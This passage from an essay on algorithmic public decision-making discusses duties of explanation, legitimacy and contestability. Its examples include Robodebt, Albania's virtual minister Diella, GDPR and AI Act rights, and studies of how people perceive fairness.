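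Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls her argument excellent and complementary to his own, which concerns a duty owed mainly to the whole political community. He argues that power over others raises three questions: what the powerful use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. A good answer to the first does not settle the other two, which the public can answer only if it can find out how officials reached their decisions and who authorised them.

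To show why authority can't be secret, Lazar imagines a town whose computer picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The passer-by can't tell the constable from an impostor, so the order gives her no reason to obey, and the town has failed to give the constables authority.

The difference between Lazar and Vredenburgh shows up when a decision is correct. Suppose the cleaner does earn too much, but a programmer at the software company set the income limit without asking the council, which would have chosen the same limit. She may have little to complain about, but the voters have a complaint because someone they never authorised made a rule for their city.

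Because the duty is owed to the public, Lazar doesn't think an agency must explain every decision in advance. It must be able to do so on request, in a way that lets a reasonably competent citizen judge whether it is using its power properly. Most of what he asks for does not require a map of the model's internal calculations:

| What the public needs to check | What the agency would have to show |
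|---|---|
| Which rules the system applied | The rules, and any changes made to fit them into software |
| Whether it used suitable evidence | The data behind the model |
| Whether it treated like cases alike | Tests that change only a detail that should not matter, such as race |
| Whether the result was robust | Tests of whether a tiny change in the data, or an equally good model, would reverse it |
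| Who was responsible | A record of who made each choice and who authorised them |

The third test can miss discrimination because software can infer race from other details, such as an address. Changing only the recorded race may then leave the result the same.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much the first row can reveal. Its software spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have been overpaid benefits. Suppose a man earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide his 26,000 dollars across the whole year and count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. As Lazar puts it, the system applied rules "it had no business applying". Anyone who had ever lost a job could see the problem once they knew the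 rule.

Explanations for individuals can also have drawbacks. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to look for support for terrorist groups in foreign students' social media posts, and it reportedly revoked 1,400 visas within six weeks. Students received no evidence. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks what kind of explanation a government should give in such cases. One popular answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result, such as having more money in the bank.

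Pamuk worries that such advice gives the state more power over people's lives. She imagines a child protection system telling parents that they would get their child back if they moved house or had mental health treatment. They could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would also treat the decision as a problem with the parents and not help them question the system. She thinks full technical disclosure mostly empowers experts at private companies.

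She argues that governments should instead justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, in moral and political terms the public can understand. That would satisfy the voters in Lazar's argument but not the parents, who can't use a report on how the system treats families in general to get their child back. They would need to know what the agency believed about them, which it could tell them without ordering them to move house.

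### Rules that people can recognise

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri asks when people will accept the authority of an AI system. He treats legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this view, an accurate system can still lack legitimacy, because people who can't follow its reasons may see even correct decisions as arbitrary. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them clearly and treat people with respect.

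Abiri accepts that agencies can't always explain a single output. In those cases he proposes three substitutes:

- **Stable published principles** that say what the system is for and what it will not do.
- **Short letters in plain language** that give reasons for decisions with serious consequences.
- **A second look**, meaning a predictable way to challenge a result and get a reasoned answer.

The city could publish a rule that its software may select claims for checking but never refuse one. The cleaner's letter could then say, "We selected your claim for a check. Our caseworker refused it because your March payslip was 40 euros over the limit. You have until 3 May to ask another caseworker to look at it." The letter doesn't explain why the software selected her, but it gives her a reason for the refusal that she can understand. This works only if the caseworker really decides. If the caseworker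 always follows the software, the letter gives an acceptable-sounding reason for a decision the caseworker didn't make.

An agency might also satisfy people without deserving to, as placebic explanations sometimes do. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, in which people saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had the form of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. He warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing.

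*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) starts from Anthropic's method of training its models on a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. Publishing the list makes the system's general aims easier to understand, although particular answers may remain opaque. But an unelected company wrote it. Abiri proposes that citizens help write such a constitution through hearings and assemblies, and that governments then require or strongly encourage developers to train their leading models on it.

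He calls this a thought experiment, and it depends on models following the document. A majority could also write principles that a minority has good reason to reject, which is the problem Rawls began with. Public authorship shows who chose the rules, but the minority would still be entitled to reasons it could accept.

### When good results seem to be enough

Many people would give up an explanation for a better result. Lazar discusses the philosopher Alex John London's argument that patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over an understandable one that works less well. People also trust experienced doctors who sense that something is wrong before they can say what. If good results can justify relying on a drug or a doctor, perhaps they can justify relying on an algorithm. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, go further and argue that using power well is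 enough to give someone the right to it.

Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in controlled trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust that their doctor wants them to recover. A judge who jails a defendant because of a risk score never learns whether the defendant would have offended if released. A government agency may also want something different from the people it decides about, as when a tax office has to recover a set amount each year.

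How well this reply works depends on the decision. A benefits office can check its results better than a judge can, because it can have caseworkers examine a random sample of refusals. If they found almost no mistakes year after year, that would be a strong argument for the software. But it would do little to help the few people the software had wrongly refused, who would still need to show that their refusals were mistakes.

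Lazar also argues that good results are not all that matters. People have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. He compares someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and does well by luck with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The second person is more in control of her life, and Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that understands why its officials act as they do.

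Someone who cares only about results may not find this persuasive, but reasons can also improve results. Suppose a city decides 20,000 renewals a year. One program gives no reasons and is right 95 percent of the time, so it makes 1,000 mistakes. Another gives reasons that people can check and is right 93 percent of the time, so it makes 1,400. If the reasons help people get more than 400 of those mistakes corrected, the less accurate program leaves fewer mistakes.

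That calculation assumes that nobody can correct the silent program's mistakes. The kind of mistake also matters, since someone who wrongly receives a benefit is unlikely to complain. If most of the 1,400 mistakes were overpayments, giving reasons might not lead to enough corrections to make up the difference, and the choice would again depend on how much people value understanding their government.

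### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal, where it appeared as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body under the prime minister, had developed it with Microsoft.

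Diella can't resign, face questions under oath or go to prison. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for it politically. The decree made political responsibility clearer than the title "minister" suggested, but it left open who would answer to a company that lost a particular tender. The government didn't explain at the time what human oversight there would be.

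Rama presented the appointment as a way to make tenders completely free of corruption, a long-standing problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union. For supporters, the advantage of a program was that nobody could bribe or threaten it. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional, and its leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella. Critics also saw the appointment as a publicity stunt. Opposition members protested loudly when the avatar addressed parliament by video that month to defend its place in government.

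In October, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party. In December, the director and deputy director of the agency that had developed Diella were under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations did not prove their guilt, and the case did not show that anyone had tampered with Diella. But opponents could cite it as a reason to distrust the people behind the system, while supporters could cite it as a reason to take tenders away from officials.

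Fighting corruption is a purpose that nearly everyone in Albania could accept, so the appointment passes that part of Binns's test. The claim that software will achieve it is harder to defend. A corrupt official could write a tender for lorries so that only one supplier's model qualifies, and a program that applied the criteria correctly would then award that supplier the contract. The program would also need a rule for weighing price against quality or local jobs, and the government would have to justify that rule to the companies that lose.

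Volkov's reply to Danaher also looks less troubling here, because Rama and his officials still have duties even if Diella has none. Lazar's argument would require a record of who wrote each tender, who set the scoring rule and who approved the award. Vredenburgh's would entitle a losing company to an explanation it could use, such as "Your bid was 4 percent cheaper, but it lacked the safety certificate the tender required."

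Abiri's account helps explain the appeal of a minister with a face, a costume and a speech to parliament, since these make a new kind of power look familiar. But a losing bidder learns nothing from them about the decision. Good results might win over some doubters, but they would be hard to measure, because successful bribery leaves few records. The government could publish how many companies bid for each contract and how prices compare with those in similar countries. More bidders and lower prices would be some evidence of progress, though they would not show whether Diella or the arrests had caused it.

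## How people can contest a decision

A reason is only useful to the cleaner if she can act on it. If her letter gives the wrong figure for her March income, she needs someone to check her payslip and restore the benefit. For that to happen, she has to know about the decision, know that she can appeal, and have grounds she can check. Her reviewer must be able to change the result and should respond to her argument. If the same fault has affected hundreds of other tenants, the office also has to fix the software.

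### Where a challenge breaks down

Some people never appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explained them inadequately or given too little information about appeals. A tenant who doesn't know that software scored her file won't ask what data it used, and one who thinks computers are objective may not suspect a mistake.

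The cleaner's original letter told her only that her claim did not meet the threshold. She could send payslips, her lease or proof of how many people live in her flat, but she would be guessing which of these mattered. If a botched data transfer caused the refusal, perhaps none of them would help.

A reviewer who sees only the score can check that the file contains the right income, but not whether the model gave it a sensible weight. Lyons and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what a human reviewer should do. She might check the data, check how the algorithm worked or decide the case afresh, and she would need to know which rules to follow. Reviewers also get tired and have their own biases. If the office allows ten minutes per file and makes reviewers justify every departure from the score, most appeals will probably repeat the first decision.

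The tenant can't tell from a reply such as "We have confirmed the original decision" whether anybody read her payslip. Some people get no reply at all. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Users often got no instructions for appealing, and some complained that the platform never answered.

An office that doesn't record why its reviewers overturned decisions can't learn from those reversals. Sixty successful appeals by tenants might all result from one faulty transfer, but in sixty separate files the errors look unrelated.

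The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose the city decides 20,000 renewals a year and wrongly refuses 1,440 tenants. Of these, 80 percent know that they can appeal, half of those can see a ground for it, half of those go ahead, and 60 percent of those win:

1,440 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 173

The other 1,267 wrong refusals stand. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections to 288. Giving everyone a reason they could check in their refusal letters would raise it to 346, even with the same imperfect reviewers. In either case, most of the wrong refusals would remain unless somebody used the successful appeals to find and fix the cause.

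### One decision or the whole system

Lyons and colleagues wanted to know what people mean by contestability. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient way to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". The proposal received more than 130 written responses. The researchers read the 116 that were published and analysed the 65 that discussed appeals, redress or related ideas. These came from companies such as Microsoft, universities, public bodies and community groups.

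The respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they broadly saw it as protection for individuals against a more powerful decision-maker. Most expected it to work much like an appeal against a human decision, with an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch human errors would also catch errors made by an algorithm. The responses came mostly from academia and business, so they are weak evidence of what refused tenants would want.

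Some respondents thought people should also be able to contest the training data, the decision rules and the effects on whole groups. Several suggested class actions, and Victoria's information commissioner supported letting people object to a system that might affect them in future.

Challenging a system takes different evidence from challenging a single decision. The cleaner needs her payslip to overturn her own refusal, but she needs figures for thousands of tenants to show that the software treats part-time workers unfairly. If it wrongly refuses 12 percent of qualified part-time workers and 6 percent of qualified full-time workers, nobody could see that difference from a single refusal letter. She could also be right about the software and still lose her own case if she earned too much to qualify.

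Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can win many individual cases without stopping a system. In its debt notices, the government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts because of faults in the scheme itself. But the government kept using the system, and many people never contested their notices. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action began.

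Appeals can even help protect a bad system. AI Now found that governments had used their appeals processes "to resist oversight and reform", claiming that ordinary appeals would correct any errors. Lyons and colleagues therefore call appeals the last line of defence. They favour an approach that the legal scholar Marco Almada calls contestability by design, in which the people a system will affect help design it. Someone with irregular shifts might well have noticed what was wrong with averaging a year's income. But consulting people before launch would not catch a data transfer that goes wrong two years later.

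### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, is the closest thing in EU law to a general right to contest an algorithm's decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the person has agreed to it or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights may depend heavily on national rules.

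The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could have a caseworker approve every score and then argue that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A tenant could argue by analogy that a caseworker who almost never departs from the score is not really making the decision.

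Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and, citing a trade secret, refused to tell her more. The information it did send suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't explain the refusal and made it hard to challenge.

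The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the ruling, the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand them. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from explaining the decision.

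A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law had generally denied people access in such cases, but the EU Court of Justice ruled out blanket exclusions of that kind.

The ruling is less demanding in another respect, because the court suggested that companies might only have to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that worries Pamuk. Lyons and colleagues cite work suggesting that such explanations are unlikely to give people enough information to contest a decision in court.

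### An explanation right with a disputed start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask whoever used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used to judge benefit claims, creditworthiness and exam results. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

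The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and it is now unclear when this right begins. The marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) gives a general start date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, which would mean people have had the right since August. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date in a consumer manual before the amendment. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the general date.

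But the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers have postponed until 2 December 2027 the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that none of these systems counts as high-risk yet. A claimant could reply that lawmakers delayed the rule because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026), which has little to do with explaining a refusal to a tenant. The claimant's reading seems to fit the purpose of the delay better, but the company's argument from the definition is serious, and the courts may have to decide.

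Even if the claimant is right, few people may know that they can ask. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this duty as having a grace period, and lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that contains it to December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require anyone to tell a tenant about such software, even though she may have a right to ask about it.

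The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by the postponed date only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that bought its software in 2025 and never redesigned it might try to refuse explanations until then.

The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but the article gives them no right to a new decision. People can complain to a supervisory authority under Article 85 if they think someone has broken the Act, though the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work.

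### Access for researchers, and weaker rights in Australia

An individual user of an online platform often can't tell what has happened. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their posts and to let them complain. Platforms may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

Article 40 of the same law lets researchers ask a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data, which no user has, to study systemic risks such as those to elections or free expression. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems.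 Another provision gives researchers, including those at non-profit groups, access to data that is already public.

Internal data could answer questions that the academics who studied TikTok's outage had to leave open, such as what the feed showed different people. But their dispute was about American users, and research under Article 40 has to concern risks in the EU. The procedure for getting internal data began only in October 2025. Platforms have not always shared even public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to it.

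The amended AI Act may help with chatbots on these platforms. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the office can order a company to explain such a system and provide access to it.

Australians have weaker rights against companies. They can ask for a review of many government decisions, but no general equivalent of Article 22 covers decisions by companies. The contestability principle that Lyons and colleagues studied is voluntary, and the Law Council of Australia objected that there can be no proper contestability without enforcement. From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. If a phone company turns an Australian down, she may then learn that it uses software for such decisions,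 but the rule does not entitle her to know why it refused her.

### When secrecy suits the decision-maker

Organisations often defend secrecy by citing trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did, or by warning that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that regulators should not take these claims at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another person's behalf but has interests of their own. For instance, a letting agent may prefer a quick deal to a good one, and the landlord can't attend every viewing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and those who run algorithmic systems as its agents, who partly choose how much the public can find out about their work.

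Cofone and Strandburg do not want every organisation to publish everything. They would start with an error profile, which records how often a system makes each kind of mistake and for which groups. Suppose that 18,000 of the 20,000 tenants who apply to the city qualify for the benefit and 2,000 do not. The city can choose between two cut-offs:

| | Strict cut-off | Milder cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified tenants refused | 1,440 (8%) | 540 (3%) |
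| Unqualified tenants paid | 20 (1%) | 200 (10%) |
| All mistakes | 1,460 | 740 |

The city uses the strict cut-off, which makes about twice as many mistakes, but nearly all of them save the city money. This does not prove bad faith, since the council may have decided openly that overpayments are worse. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the city should disclose more if the error profile is lopsided or shows a large gap between groups, unless the city can justify the pattern. Disclosing the profile alone would not show tenants how to cheat or give competitors anything to copy.

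After the COMPAS dispute, it seems sensible to treat a gap in error rates between groups as a good reason to ask how the system works, even though the gap is poor proof of discrimination.

For the profile to be fair, however, somebody independent would need to re-examine a random sample of decisions. If the city counted only the refusals that tenants overturned on appeal, it would report 173 mistakes instead of 1,440.

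It is also less obvious that a private lender acts for the public, since its directors answer to shareholders who may be happy with a lopsided profile. Cofone and Strandburg apply their argument only to some private decision-makers and to varying degrees, so regulators have to work out when the duty applies.

Some secrecy is justified too. If people learned that the benefits office never checks claims below 400 euros, dishonest applicants would claim 399. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such gaming is harmful, but they do not count it as gaming when people use what they learn to become eligible or to avoid a refusal they don't deserve. They would also let regulators order different disclosures for different audiences, so an auditor could see the 400-euro rule even if applicants could not.

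### What people can learn about an opaque model

Cofone and Strandburg argue that meaningful disclosure is possible even for a model that nobody can interpret. An organisation can still describe the model's training data and main design choices, for example. This claim holds up well for people challenging a whole system. Knowing that the American hospital algorithm predicted costs helped researchers find its main fault without decoding its internals. If the cleaner's city revealed that its model had learned from past fraud investigations, critics could ask whether investigators had mostly looked at part-time workers.

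The claim is weaker for a tenant who wants to know why the model refused her. Error rates describe thousands of cases, and a description of the training data does not show how the model weighed the items in her file. The office could change one item at a time and see whether the result changes, but this can mislead. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has moved recently or has an irregular income, and both are true of her. Changing either item alone would not change the result, so the office could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

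Platforms and chatbot companies often change their systems, so a disclosure may describe an outdated version. Under Abiri's proposals, an agency can avoid this problem more easily because a caseworker can give a reason that the tenant can check.

### Whether people find the process fairer

Explanations and appeals might also make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 267 people and an imaginary loan application. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether the applicant could contest it. People rated the information as fairer when the applicant got an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when the applicant could contest the decision. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived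 fairness, but it may still be worth having because a reviewer can correct mistakes.

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues got a more discouraging result in a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. They tested several kinds of appeal, and none made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the platform's inconsistency, which an appeal against one decision can do little to address.

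In three experiments that Reuben Binns and colleagues published in 2018, the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when each participant could compare several styles. Real applicants usually get only one explanation, so its style may matter less than one would expect.

In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied how 103 students in an online course responded to real essay grades, which an algorithm had adjusted from the grades their classmates gave. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they also got a short explanation of how it worked. Their trust fell again when they got more detail, including the original grades. The explanation made no difference to students who got the grade they expected.

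People may care more about being able to change a result than about having it explained. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Letting the group adjust the division made it seem fairer. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not, and explaining the outcomes had mixed effects. Neighbours sharing a few goods can adjust the division more easily than a city can adjust its housing budget.

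Objecting can also make people feel more fairly treated even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students did a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still found it fairer than those who had no say did.

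That experiment did not involve AI, but an agency could easily exploit the same effect. It could open a friendly complaints line that never overturns a decision, then point to its satisfaction scores while all 1,440 wrong refusals stood. To find out whether appeals work, an independent reviewer would have to reconsider a random sample of rejected appeals and publish how many were wrongly rejected.

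None of these studies followed people with rival theories about the same system, so they can't show whether winning or losing an appeal changes what someone believes about the system. They also can't show whether it would bring the tenants' group and the programmers closer to agreement.

### Matching the remedy to the dispute

An appeal, an independent audit and a public debate can each settle some disagreements and not others:

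| Disagreement | Individual appeal | Independent audit | Public deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this tenant's income over the limit? | Can settle it, if the reviewer sees the payslip | Usually too broad | Unsuitable |
| Does the software refuse part-time workers more often? | Covers only people who appeal | Can settle it, with enough data | Can demand an audit |
| Did the council tune it to save money? | Rarely reaches the question | Can find a pattern, but not the motive | Can demand an inquiry |
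| How many wrong refusals are acceptable? | Applies the existing rule | Can count what each option costs | Can choose, though the losers may still object |

None of the three is well suited to finding out what officials intended. Courts and parliamentary inquiries are better at this because they can often demand internal documents and question people under oath.

People usually need an audit before they can properly debate a dispute about values. An auditor could tell the residents that the milder cut-off would mean 900 fewer wrong refusals and 180 more wrong payments. Without those figures, they would mostly argue about how the software works. The auditor has no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile, but residents could discuss it and advise the council, which would then have to defend its choice.

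Even if the council chose the milder rule fairly, the tenants that rule still wrongly refused would need a way to appeal. Deliberation also tends to favour people with time to spare. If the council meets on weekday evenings, the cleaner may be at work, so the council would do better to choose participants by lot and pay them for the working hours they miss.
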